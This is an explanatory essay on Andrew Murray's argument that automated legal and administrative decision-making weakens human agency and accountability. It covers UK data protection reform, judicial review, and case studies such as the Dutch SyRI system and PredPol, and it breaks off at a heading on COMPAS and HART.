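# Andrew Murray on automated decision-making and human agency in law

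## Andrew Murray's work and the law on automated decisions

Andrew Murray is a scholar of technology law and Dean of the London School of Economics (LSE) Law School. He argues that handing legal and administrative decisions to software weakens human agency (people's capacity to act independently and make free choices) and makes the state's decisions harder to understand and challenge. According to LSE, Murray graduated in law from Edinburgh in 1994, joined the school in 2000, and has written on the control of digital systems since then. His textbook *Information Technology Law* reached its fifth edition in 2023. In 2018/19 he was specialist adviser to the House of Lords Communications Committee for its inquiry "Regulating in a Digital World". He also helped draft Saudi Arabia's e-commerce law.

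The argument developed over eleven years, in these texts and talks:

- *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2015), Murray's inaugural lecture, introduced the ideas of assisted, supplementary and autonomous decision-making. It also predicted that within 50 to 100 years everything lawyers now understand about law would become incorrect.
- Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, argued that regulators should manage the risks of particular uses of AI as well as the ethical issues. Julia Black, the co-author, is also an LSE law professor.
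- The Asser Lecture of 2020, whose text came out in 2021 as *Almost Human*, asks whether datafication, the reduction of a person or situation to data values that a machine can process, threatens the rule of law. LSE's *Professor Andrew Murray on Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) announced the book that September.
- *Automated public decision making and the need for regulation* (2024), an article in LSE Public Policy Review, turns to the state in particular and calls for a policy on automated decisions in public services.
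- *Algorithmic power and the fragility of accountability*, a short article that Solicitors Journal published on 24 November 2025, treats opacity (the state of a system whose reasons nobody outside can see) as a constitutional problem.
- Early in 2026 Sir Colin Birss, who as Chancellor of the High Court heads its business and property work, invited Murray to address the annual conference of the Business and Property Courts judges. The subject, according to Inner Temple's *Solicitors' Company Masters' Lecture*, was the limits to the uses of AI in judging.
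- *Digital Legal Agents and Access to Justice* (2026), a lecture to the City of London Solicitors' Company on 20 May, draws a line between administering the law, which Murray thinks AI can do where the law works mechanically, and adjudicating, which he thinks it cannot.

Murray's subject has become more ordinary over time. In 2015 Murray expected sentient machines soon, and wanted lawyers to rethink what a legal person is. The paper with Black is largely about history. It draws its warning from the internet, which governments left mostly to the market until a handful of platforms were setting the rules. Medicines were handled differently, because regulators insist on approval before sale where a mistake could kill people. By 2024 Murray is concerned with tools that public authorities already use. Murray singles out the state because, unlike a bank, which customers can leave, it can compel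 people to use its services and bind them by its decisions.

### What an automated decision is

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to shape a decision that an official signs. Welfare benefits are a common public-sector example. Someone who has lost a job applies to the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the British benefits system, and enters their earnings, savings, rent and household size. Software can compare these entries with other records, calculate an award and issue the letter, or it can flag the claim as suspicious and pass it to a member of staff.

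A minister told Parliament in March 2025 that the department had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active, and that they had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours. Counsel's *Good decision making*, which reports the figures, notes that the minister did not say what period they covered. "Handled" could also mean anything from filing a document to refusing a payment. The register of algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making kept by Public Law Project, a legal charity, may be a better guide to how widespread consequential systems are. It listed 55 tools as of 2025, but the true number is probably higher because the charity can list only the tools it knows about.

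Some of this software follows fixed rules. A programmer takes a rule from the regulations, for example that a claimant with savings above a certain limit gets nothing, and writes it as an instruction that the program applies to every case. If the rule is wrong, it is wrong for thousands of people at once, but someone who can read the code can find the faulty line.

In machine learning, a program derives its rule from past cases instead of following one written by a person. Developers give the program cases with known outcomes, such as 100,000 old claims that investigators marked as honest or fraudulent, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. It then scores new claims using the same pattern, which may depend on a combination of details that no official would have thought to look at. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, observes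 in Judicature's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* that even well-informed people cannot always predict what such a program will produce.

Murray's problem can arise without machine learning. In the Solicitors Journal article, he attributes opacity to commercial secrecy as well as to complexity. If the supplier refuses to disclose the rules, a program of forty fixed rules is as opaque to the claimant as a neural network.

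### Rule of law, due process and judicial review

The rule of law requires those who hold power to exercise it under known rules and give reasons that people can challenge. An official cannot stop a claimant's payment just because they think the claimant undeserving. They need a legal power to stop it and must be able to say why that power applies. For Murray, the process must be visible, contestable and reasoned, even when the outcome is good. A system that calculated all awards correctly would still fail this standard if no claimant could find out how it reached them.

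Due process is fair procedure in the individual case: notice, a hearing, reasons and a way to contest the decision. English lawyers more often call it procedural fairness. For the benefit claimant, it means simple things such as a letter explaining the refusal, a chance to send in the missing payslip, and somewhere to appeal. Claimants can usually appeal to a tribunal, which can reconsider the facts and replace the decision.

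Many other public decisions carry no such appeal, and the main remedy is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Beatrice Wood, an associate at a solicitors' firm, explains in Local Government Lawyer that the court assesses how the authority reached its decision, not the merits of the decision. If the claimant wins, the court will often quash the decision and send it back to the authority, which may lawfully reach the same result again through a proper process.

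A long-standing rule of judicial review requires decision-makers to consider what is relevant and ignore what is irrelevant. When a human official makes the decision, the court can check this by reading the file and the reasons. In *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* (2025), Joseph Summers, a research fellow at Public Law Project, asks how the rule could apply to a machine-learning model that flags a benefit claim as probably fraudulent, when the patterns behind the flag may make no sense to a human reader. The claimant cannot tell whether the model used only relevant information, and the authority may not know either.

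In a speech on automation, Sales, a senior judge, argued for embracing digital government. But he acknowledged that administrative law developed to hold human officials to account, and questioned how well the courts' methods suit automated decisions.

### Article 22 and its replacement in the UK

Judicial review applies only to public bodies and others who exercise public functions. The rules that explicitly address automated decisions are in data protection law, which also covers companies.

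Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree (quoted by the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley, 2021). Refusing a benefit would qualify, but choosing which advertisement to show normally would not. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes that necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it.

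When a decision is based on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. When legislation authorises the decision, it must provide "suitable measures" of protection, and Daly points out in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that many different safeguards could count as suitable. The exception for legislation matters most for governments, since they can pass laws authorising their own systems.

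The word "solely" limits the article more than any other part of it. If the word is read literally, the article stops applying as soon as an official signs the decision. The EU's Court of Justice read it less literally in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that receives the score draws strongly on it. The judgment came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, but they may take account of it.

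Britain copied the GDPR, including Article 22, into domestic law when it left the EU. In 2021 a taskforce reporting to the prime minister recommended deleting the article as burdensome and costly. According to New Statesman, the taskforce reasoned that some AI systems decide better than people do, so human review is unnecessary. Parliament eventually took a middle course. According to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

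The Act generally allows an organisation to take a significant decision by software alone, provided that it puts safeguards in place, whereas the old article prohibited this unless an exception applied. The organisation must give people information about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The older, stricter approach still applies to decisions that use special category data, which includes sensitive information about health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. For these decisions, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest.

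So a department that works out a housing payment from rent and income can now leave the whole decision to software and deal with objections afterwards, while a department that assesses disability from medical records faces the tighter rule. Summers, writing while the Act was still a bill, thought this was the wrong dividing line, because how much a decision can help or harm someone does not depend on the category of data behind it. The criticism seems right, since losing a home over a rent calculation is as bad as losing it over a medical assessment. Summers did not want the old article back either. He preferred to treat human involvement as a matter of degree, with more of it where a decision calls for empathy, judgement or discretion.

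### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Under Article 22A, a decision is "solely" automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour). It also lets ministers decide by regulation whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement.

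Official guidance has to fill in the rest. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, a guide for London councils to the law as of January 2026, similarly asks for competent and timely review. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted on new draft guidance between 31 March and 29 May 2026, and the responses are to inform a final version.

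Two examples from Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* should pass. In one, a human resources department reviews an AI hiring tool's choices before deciding whom to interview. In the other, a bank uses an automated credit search as one of several factors in deciding on a loan. A clerk who approves every recommendation in a queue without opening the files should fail.

The answer matters because a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the special safeguards altogether. An authority therefore has a reason to say that its staff were involved. *Struggling to combat the code* (2025), an article on the Australian public law site AUSPUBLAW, calls this claim virtually impossible for the person affected to disprove, since the authority holds all the information about what its staff did. The same article found no UK court decision in which anyone had successfully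 relied on Article 22, the earlier, stricter version of the law. In practice, a benefit claimant whose file an official glanced at for ten seconds may have weaker data protection rights than one whose file no official saw.

### The Law Commission's project

The Law Commission, the statutory body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, has taken up the public-law side of the problem. It suggested automated decision-making as a possible topic in a consultation that opened in March 2021, paused the whole programme in February 2023 and resumed it after the July 2024 general election. Its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025), published that September, lists public sector automated decision-making among ten new projects and places it under the Ministry of Justice.

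In its description of the project, reproduced in SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, the Commission says that no specific legal framework governs the state's use of automated decisions and that judicial review is not well suited to examining them. It is often unclear whether an authority may lawfully use software to carry out a particular statutory function. If an Act gives a decision to "the Secretary of State", courts have long accepted that a civil servant may take it on the minister's behalf, but software does not fit that rule because it is not a civil servant. Most statutes have no provision on automated decisions, but the Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make benefits decisions so long as an officer is responsible for its operation.

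Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reports that the Commission will examine whether new legislation is needed, and that the Commission thinks building a framework could reasonably be considered the most significant current challenge in public law. In September 2025, Wood described the research as at a very early stage. Murray had called for a robust policy with regulatory oversight the year before. The Commission now agrees that there is a gap, but it did not commit to a particular way of filling it when it adopted the project, and Parliament will still need to act on whatever it recommends.

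## How automated decisions reduce human agency

A statute could settle when an authority may leave a decision to software, but it would not by itself answer the argument of the Asser Lecture, which starts from what law is. Law, as Murray (2021) puts it in *Almost Human*, is about agency. He takes from the legal scholar Jeremy Webber the observation that people create law consciously, and he describes law as the distillation of a community's collective agency. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

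1. People make law by exercising their agency, and the rule of law depends on their continuing to exercise it.
2. Handing a decision to software requires datafication, which strips out whatever nobody can count.
3. People then choose among the options that the software presents, and institutions judge people on the data that remain.
4. People therefore have less control over their own choices and over how others judge them.
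5. As human agency weakens, so does the rule of law.

Murray gave two reasons for linking human agency to the rule of law when he spoke to van den Meerssche just before the lecture, in *The Time has Come for International Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*. The first is that people who appear in court before an algorithm instead of a judge become sets of data points and lose their context, which Murray calls slightly dehumanising. The second concerns lawmaking, because legislators, judges, campaigners and voters increasingly learn about the world through software that picks what they see. A populist with a little money can plant a false story on social media, where the algorithm amplifies it because readers like it, and perhaps win an election as a result.

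The lawmaking example is plausible, but it needs evidence of how many votes such feeds change, and Murray gives none in the interview. It also has little to do with whether software should assess a benefit claim. Murray does not go as far as predicting that AI will undermine the rule of law. He says people need to understand what it means when something else selects their information.

### Assisted, supplementary and autonomous decisions

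Murray's three types of decision differ in how much they leave to a person. Roughly, in an assisted decision, software finds and arranges the information and a person chooses. In a supplementary decision, software also does part of the judging, for instance by assigning a risk score, and the person does the rest. In an autonomous decision, the software acts without a person's approval.

Suppose someone looking for a flat enters a budget and a district, and a website shows them 20 flats out of 400. They choose freely among the 20, but they had no say in the ranking that hid the other 380. This is an assisted decision. Even here, the software has narrowed the options before the person starts to choose, which is why Murray thinks human agency shrinks well before a machine takes over completely. If the site also scores each flat for value and the person relies on the score, the decision is supplementary.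 It becomes autonomous if the software picks a flat and signs the lease.

In *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, Danaher (2019) describes a similar mechanism, in which algorithmic tools shape choices by affecting which options people see and which they feel encouraged to take.

Whether the flat-hunter has lost anything depends on what the website is compared with. Few people would read 400 listings, and without the website they might have found six flats in an estate agent's window. Murray accepts that algorithms may give people more choices than they would otherwise have, but replies that people don't know what they are giving up in return. For assisted decisions, then, the claim that agency shrinks is weak if agency means the number of options, but stronger if it includes knowing why those options are offered.

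### The bank loan

The lecture's main example is an application for a bank loan. The form asks whether the applicant smokes. Someone who smokes occasionally must answer yes or no, and neither answer describes them well. The same applicant has taken a course in money management, which seems relevant to whether they will repay, but the form has no box for it. If the software turns them down, the clerk can only repeat the result.

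Better design would solve some of this. The bank could ask how many cigarettes the applicant smokes in a week. The course is harder to account for, because nobody can foresee every fact that might matter. Adding a box for it may not help much either, because if only three in 10,000 past borrowers took such a course, a machine-learning system would have almost no data from which to learn how it affects repayment. A person can reason without statistics from the fact that this applicant used to miss payments, then learned to budget, and has missed none since.

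The example also helps explain automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own knowledge or other evidence. Suppose the bank does let the clerk overrule the software. The clerk has seen the course certificate and thinks the loan is sound, but the software recommends refusal. The clerk can't tell whether it missed the course or found a more serious problem. If the clerk approves the loan and the borrower defaults, the clerk will have to explain why they ignored the system. Nobody is likely to ask about a good customer the bank turned away, so it is easier to let the refusal stand. Murray worries similarly about military officers who approve drone strikes on targets that software has selected.

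A clerk who can only repeat an automated result may be unable to help, even if they distrust the machine completely. This lack of power needs a different remedy from automation bias. Training clerks to be sceptical is useless if they cannot overrule the result, and giving them that power does not reduce automation bias.

None of this requires AI, since a paper form and a strict rulebook would treat the occasional smoker the same way. Banks also have a good reason to use rigid forms, because a manager who could consider everything about an applicant could also judge them by their accent.

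### Raz's conditions and the four harms

For a test of when a choice is a person's own, Murray turns to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On Murray's summary, people control their decisions only if they have the capacity to choose, options to choose from, and freedom to choose without interference. He told van den Meerssche that algorithms affect autonomy in four ways. He calls the harms to a person's own choices internal and the harms from decisions about that person external:

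- *Limited choices (internal, positive).* The algorithm offers options that fit values someone has set in advance, and the person cannot see those values.
- *Hidden choices (internal, negative).* The algorithm removes options before the person sees anything.
- *Judgment from collected data (external, positive).* The algorithm profiles a person from what it has observed or asked for. The smoker's yes or no belongs here.
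- *Judgment that misses better information (external, negative).* More relevant facts exist, but the designers did not program the system to consider them or did not give it access. The money-management course belongs here.

Limited and hidden choices are hard to tell apart because any shortlist leaves options out. It may be useful to distinguish them by what the person can notice. Someone looking for a flat can see the 20 flats listed and wonder how they were ranked, but can't wonder about a particular flat that never appeared.

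Murray connects the four harms mainly with freedom from interference, though they also bear on Raz's other two conditions. Hidden choices reduce people's options. People's capacity to choose also suffers, in a looser sense, because it is hard to weigh options sensibly without knowing how they were selected. The case seems weakest for interference. Murray explains this condition as freedom from coercion, and a website that ranks flats does not threaten anyone. It may manipulate people if its owner ranks flats by commission while pretending to rank them by quality, but that depends on what the owner does, not on the use of an algorithm.

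The external harms fit Raz's test less well. When a bank's automated system refuses a loan, the applicant loses an option, but they would lose the same option if a human manager refused. *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* (Lucy, 2024) gives an account of agency that fits these cases better. Lucy, a legal philosopher at Durham, starts from patients and victims of crime, who tend to ask to know what is happening and to have a part in it. On this account, agents know something about the world, engage with it deliberately, and have some control over how they do so. Lucy distinguishes agency from autonomy, which is the ability to step back from one's desires and decide which to act on.

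Murray uses "autonomy" and "agency" almost interchangeably. Lucy's distinction between them makes it easier to say what the loan applicant has lost. They can still decide what sort of life they want, so their autonomy is intact. But they have no part in the loan decision, because there is nobody they can usefully tell about the course.

The two external harms are also in tension. When a system misses relevant facts, the obvious remedy is to collect more data about the applicant. A bank that wants to learn about every money-management course may end up reading everyone's bank statements and emails.

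### Delegating as a choice

In *Algorithms Challenge Human Autonomous Choice*, Gal (2017), a law professor at the University of Haifa, examines three reasons for valuing choice. Gal writes about consumers who use software to shop for them, such as the owners of a washing machine, designed by Samsung and IBM, that orders more detergent when the supply is low.

The first reason to value human choice is efficiency, since people choose in order to get what they want. Algorithms often do this faster and more cheaply, though not for every decision, and if choosing is a skill that needs practice, people who delegate too much may get worse at it. The second reason is psychological. People shape their identity and learn responsibility through their choices, but choosing also brings doubt and overload, which an algorithm can relieve. The third reason comes from liberal political thought, which values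 people's control over their own lives for its own sake. Gal asks whether such control requires making every small decision or only the large ones. For some choices, such as whom to marry or how to vote, making the choice oneself may matter more than getting the best result.

So some reasons for valuing choice still hold when people delegate their choices to an algorithm, and delegation may even serve some of them better. Gal also describes what she calls the choice paradox, in which handing one's choices to an algorithm is itself a choice. Someone who delegates buying detergent because they never want to think about it again has arguably used their agency well. Gal's published article, *Algorithmic Challenges to Autonomous Choice* (2018), describes a conflict between efficiently satisfying people's short-term preferences and preserving their long-term ability to form preferences at all.

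Murray says he is fine with people giving up some choice to AI, provided that regulation is in place and they know what they are doing. The second condition is hard to apply, though. Most people can't follow their doctor's reasoning, but they still sensibly choose to rely on it because doctors have qualifications and duties and will answer questions. People may need that kind of assurance about software more than they need an explanation of how it works.

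Gal's paradox is a good answer to many complaints about limited or hidden choices, but it is a weak answer when others use machines to judge people. This limit also helps Murray's argument. The owner of the washing machine chose to delegate, but the loan applicant did not choose the bank's software, and someone claiming benefits cannot take their claim to another state.

### Librarians, officials and software

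If filtering reduces agency, then librarians were reducing it long before search engines existed by deciding which books to buy, and so were officials who decided which papers reached a minister's desk. Van den Meerssche put a version of this objection to Murray, pointing out that people have always made choices through the tools they had.

Murray argues that people could understand older tools. They know the limits of radio, and engineers can explain even a jumbo jet. With machine learning, he says, people can see what goes in and what comes out, but not even the programmers can say with certainty how the system gets from one to the other. The contrast with human decision-makers is less clear, because a librarian may not know why one novel appealed more than another, and an official's stated reasons may not be the real ones. But a reader can question a librarian, and a court can require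 an official to give reasons and test them against the file. Scale also matters, since one librarian's blind spot affects one library, while a popular ranking system can hide the same thing from millions of people.

Some machine-learning systems learn continuously, but many stay fixed from one release to the next. Murray therefore goes too far in saying that the data behind a machine-learning system change with every decision, so that nobody could explain them without constant updates. An examiner can run the same loan application through a fixed model twice, changing only the answer about smoking, and see whether the result changes. This shows whether the model responds to that answer, but not why. But the examiner needs access to the model, which the applicant usually lacks.

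### Applying the law as well as making it

Even if people make all law, that does not mean people must apply it in every case. Parliament sets tax rates, and few people would say the rule of law suffers when a computer calculates the tax due. A legislature also exercises collective agency when it authorises automated decisions, which is Gal's paradox applied to a whole country.

In the 2026 lecture, Murray explains that the common law grows through judgments that rework earlier authority. His examples include *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case in which Lord Atkin set out a general duty to take care not to injure one's neighbour. In such cases, judges make law as they apply it. Van Grunsven (2026) makes the related argument in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* that modern law can help people see morally important things they had overlooked,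 and that adjudication by AI would disrupt this. Both arguments are about contested cases, so neither is a reason for a person to recalculate every housing payment.

A better argument that automation threatens the rule of law applies no matter who made the law. Lucy, following the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, treats law as a way of guiding people by rules. Law can do this only if people can learn the rules in advance and are able to comply, and if officials enforce the rules as announced. An opaque system can violate both conditions. A claimant who can't discover what triggered a fraud flag doesn't know what to do differently and can't check whether the authority applied the law that Parliament passed.

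This account poses some difficulty for Murray's complaint about datafication, because Fuller also requires rules to be general, and general rules leave out most facts about a person. A speed limit, for example, is the same for good and bad drivers. Law left out context before computers existed, partly so that officials would treat people alike. The problem in the loan example therefore seems to be that the applicant has no way to argue that something left out should have counted.

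### Brownsword and Lucy on agency

Roger Brownsword, a legal scholar at King's College London, approaches agency differently, through technological management, the use of design or automation to make unwanted conduct impossible. The standard example is speeding. Lawmakers set a limit, publicise it and punish drivers who break it, which leaves each driver to decide whether to comply. A technological manager builds cars that cannot exceed the limit, which makes the roads safer but removes the driver's choice.

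In *Law's Imperfect Governance*, Brownsword (2025) thinks that people have reasons to be discontented with law, but that disorder would be worse. He also thinks that technological fixes for law's faults risk making humans and their agency less important, so any community considering them should first ask whether they are compatible with the conditions the community depends on.

Lucy develops the point about agency with a thought experiment. Imagine that technology replaces most of private law: contracts execute themselves, electronic fences guard property, and infallible machines drive the cars and perform the surgery. If everything else stayed the same, would there be less human agency? Lucy thinks so, and answers three objections:

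- People freed from dull decisions might use their agency on better things. Lucy agrees that this would be a real gain, but doubts that it will happen, given how little respect technology companies have so far shown for their users' agency.
- The agency might simply pass to the machines. Lucy accepts that machines can be agents in a thin sense, and cites a description that covers even a program for working out social security benefits. But tools matter only for their usefulness and people matter in themselves, so the transfer is still a loss.
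- Perhaps nobody can measure agency. Lucy borrows a method from the political philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter, who measure freedom as the number of actions a person is free to do, divided by the number they are either free or unfree to do. If one person can walk down a street, take a neighbour's orange juice and walk away, they score 3/3. Someone whom an electronic fence keeps from the juice scores 2/3.

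The orange juice example shows a weakness in this kind of argument, because the lost action is a theft. Lucy acknowledges that many of the lost opportunities would be opportunities to break the law, and that regretting their loss makes sense only if agency has some value even when people use it badly. Lucy also admits that counting actions in a real society would be very difficult. A later chapter, Lucy (2025), *Agency in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, weighs the advantages and disadvantages of such a change to private law and finds few grounds for optimism.

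Murray's loan applicant hasn't lost a chance to do wrong, which makes Murray's case easier to defend. Lucy's and Murray's views are closest on the right to contest decisions. In the thought experiment, a digital land register that didn't allow people to question its entries would make their capacity to challenge them useless, and a clerk who can only repeat the result has much the same effect. A bank or register could make that capacity useful again by adding a real appeal, without giving up the automation. But a car that cannot speed offers its driver no such appeal, so solving Murray's problem would leave Brownsword's unsolved.

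### What newer AI changes

General-purpose language models can now read an applicant's own account of the money-management course and the occasional cigarette, and relate both to everything else in the file. The 2021 text's description of AI as unable to draw on unrelated knowledge is therefore out of date. A loan system of that time could not have interpreted a reference to a money-management course unless somebody had built in that knowledge. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents that plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement, and that increasingly work as personal assistants and virtual coworkers.

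AI models can now read a whole letter, so datafication no longer has to reduce a person's case to yes-or-no boxes. This partly weakens the argument that automated decisions reduce human agency, where that argument relied on the limits of what machines could take in. However, a bank using such a model still decides what the model may see and whether a clerk may overrule it. The model is also harder to check than one that reads a form with forty boxes, because many more details could affect its decision. AI agents also make autonomous decisions more ordinary. Someone who asks an agent to find a flat may never see a shortlist, let alone the full set of listings.

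Murray no longer needs the older description, because in 2026 he grants that AI can summarise and predict. He argues instead that an AI system has data but, in the relevant sense, no experience. Advances in AI are less likely to overturn this claim, but it is also harder to test, since he would have to say what experience adds to a decision that a well-informed machine would miss. There may be a good answer for a judge deciding whether to extend the law of negligence, but when a clerk decides on a car loan, it is less obvious that experience matters more than having the time to listen and the power to change the result.

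## How automated government decisions fail and escape challenge

In a 2024 article, Murray turns from banks to the state, on the premise that only the state can compel people to deal with it. Murray argues that automated tools complicate people's relationship with the state because the tools can be biased or wrong, and because outsiders often cannot see how they work. The programme for a May 2024 symposium, LSE's *Beveridge 2.0* (2024), lists the paper under a more ambitious title, "The Need for a Digital Beveridge Report". The Beveridge Report of 1942 was the blueprint for the British welfare state.

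People cannot choose which state agency decides their case. English households cannot choose their water company either, but a water company cannot cancel a visa or send anyone to prison. The state also has duties that most companies do not, such as respecting human rights and making decisions that a court can review. In theory, then, the people least able to avoid an automated decision should be the most able to challenge it, but they often know too little about the decision to do so.

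The problem is likely to grow. In a speech, Sales (2025) cites a 2024 National Audit Office survey in which few British government bodies used AI widely, but 70% were piloting or planning it.

### From the data to the appeal

When a department scores benefit claims for the risk of fraud, the records it uses can contain errors or bias. An employer might report one month's wages twice, so that a claimant seems to earn too much. The claimant can correct that error by sending in a payslip. Bias is harder for a claimant to detect. If investigators have spent years concentrating on a few neighbourhoods, the records will show more fraud there than elsewhere, and a claimant can't discover this from their own payslips because the problem is in other people's files.

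The department then sets a score above which it treats a claim as suspicious. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the tool flags 80% of these and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 1,600 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones, so about three quarters of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. This may be acceptable if a flag only leads someone to check the file. It is much worse if the department stops payments before checking, but officials choose whether to do that, and the software is the same in both cases.

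An official then looks at the flag. At the Department for Work and Pensions, according to Counsel, a service called IRIS passes claims with a high fraud risk to a review team. The department also has a tool that matches medical details in claims for Employment and Support Allowance, a sickness benefit. The department says an "agent performs a case review" before deciding on an award. Computer Weekly quotes this statement but doubts that the agent's involvement is meaningful.

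Automation bias can make such a review unlawful as well as useless. When Parliament gives an official discretion, the official must consider each case and may not "fetter" that discretion by blindly following a policy. Zerilli, in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, argues that uncritical reliance on an algorithm may break this rule too. The argument is good but hard to use in court, because here too the authority holds the evidence of what its staff did.

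Finally, if the claimant's letter doesn't mention the score, they can't object to it. They may still win an appeal by proving that they were entitled to the money, but the tribunal then corrects their award and leaves the tool as it was. The department can go on flagging the next 4,900 honest people, so fair procedure for one person does not guarantee accountability for the system.

Campaigners and lawyers can try to investigate the system as a whole, but this is slow. Counsel reports that the charity Public Law Project rated six of the nine automated welfare tools on its register in September 2025 as having low transparency. Legal Action Group describes how challengers worked hard to obtain information about manual review, which went out of date when the authority changed its internal procedure. Maxwell and Tomlinson pointed out in January 2020 that if no one knows enough to bring a case,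 judges cannot clarify the law and civil servants remain unsure of their duties.

### Opacity as a constitutional problem

In his Solicitors Journal article, Murray writes that legal systems are complex but rest on intelligibility. People may dislike a law or a decision, but they are supposed to be able to understand it, challenge it and seek redress. To the person affected, he writes, a decision by an automated welfare tool can feel "both inscrutable and unassailable". He adds that such systems carry over human judgments and old biases, while their mathematical form makes the results look inevitable. He also fears that their scale and speed will overwhelm even sound guidance from regulators.

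The claim is more convincing if it means that an adviser or a judge must be able to find out, on the person's behalf, what the rule is and how it was applied. Very few people can follow the tax code, yet nobody concludes that income tax is unconstitutional. An accountant can work out how it applies to them, but nobody outside the department can do this for a fraud score whose criteria it keeps secret.

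Under English law, the state should not keep secret a policy that guides its discretion. The Court of Appeal has called doing so "the antithesis of good government". Maxwell and Tomlinson, who quote the judgment, suggest that the emerging duty of transparency behind it could be used against secret algorithms. A list of fraud criteria looks a lot like a policy, but it is less clear what a department would have to publish if its model had generated the criteria.

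But governments have a serious reason for secrecy, since fraudsters could read the criteria and avoid them. A Dutch court had to deal with that argument in the case Murray uses as his illustration.

### SyRI

SyRI, or System Risk Indication, was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking employment law. It had its own legislation from 2014. Two or more public bodies, for example a city council and the tax authority, would ask the minister for social affairs to run a project, which went roughly as follows:

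1. The bodies sent their records to a separate agency, which replaced names with codes. The legislation allowed 17 categories of data, among them work, benefits, tax, debts, housing, education and health insurance.
2. Software linked the records and compared them with a risk model, a secret set of indicators. Officials might, for instance, have treated very low water use as a sign that nobody really lived at an address.
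3. The agency restored the names of people who matched, and government analysts examined them again.
4. The ministry sent risk reports on those who remained to the participating bodies, which could open an investigation.

Several civil society groups and the trade union federation FNV sued. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But it found that the legislation was too opaque and too hard to verify to strike the fair balance required of any interference with private life.

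The government had refused to disclose the risk model, even to the court, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour. It said the model was a fairly simple decision tree, but the judges could not verify this. The legislation did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court was concerned that this created a risk of discrimination against poorer people and migrants, which the court had no means of checking. The court left open whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under the GDPR.

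The government did not appeal, but the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found in *The Algorithm Addiction* (2022) that officials had kept using a slightly altered version in some poor neighbourhoods.

For Murray, the SyRI case shows that reviewers struggle to understand what they are supposed to examine. The judges did struggle, but the government also lost because the system was opaque. The victory is a limited example for Britain because Dutch courts can refuse to apply a statute that breaches the Convention, whereas a British court can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with it and leave the rest to Parliament. Winning also took a coalition of organisations, and the judgment came more than five years after the legislation took effect. A person whom SyRI had wrongly flagged might never have known that they had grounds to sue.

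### PredPol and the Oakland simulation

PredPol, a Californian company, sold police forces software that predicted where crime would happen next. The software divided a city into squares about 150 metres wide and ranked them each day using the type, place and time of past crimes. It used no data on race.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, tested the algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They took it from an article its developers had published and used it, with the Oakland police's drug records for 2010, to select squares to patrol for each day of 2011. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents who match the census on traits such as age, race and income.

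By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records were concentrated in a few mostly poor and non-white areas. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those areas, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, though the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into it. As a result, the algorithm rated crime as steadily more likely in the areas it had already targeted.

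This was a simulation and doesn't show what police did, since Oakland did not use PredPol. The company said that its customers did not use the software for drug crime. The type of crime matters because police find most drug crime by looking for it, whereas victims report burglaries wherever they live.

A field trial in Los Angeles had results more favourable to the software. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) compared days when officers followed the algorithm with days when they followed human crime analysts, and found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Their result is still informative, but it cannot show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts may have had the same bias as the algorithm.

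Due process is also hard to apply to PredPol, because the software ranked places and made no decision about any named person. Someone whom an officer stops in a targeted square can challenge the stop, but gets no notice of the ranking that brought the officer there and cannot appeal it.

Los Angeles dropped the software in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. The software's inaccuracy may have been as serious a problem as its bias. Sankin and Mattu (2023), in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 0.5% matched a reported crime.

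### COMPAS and HART

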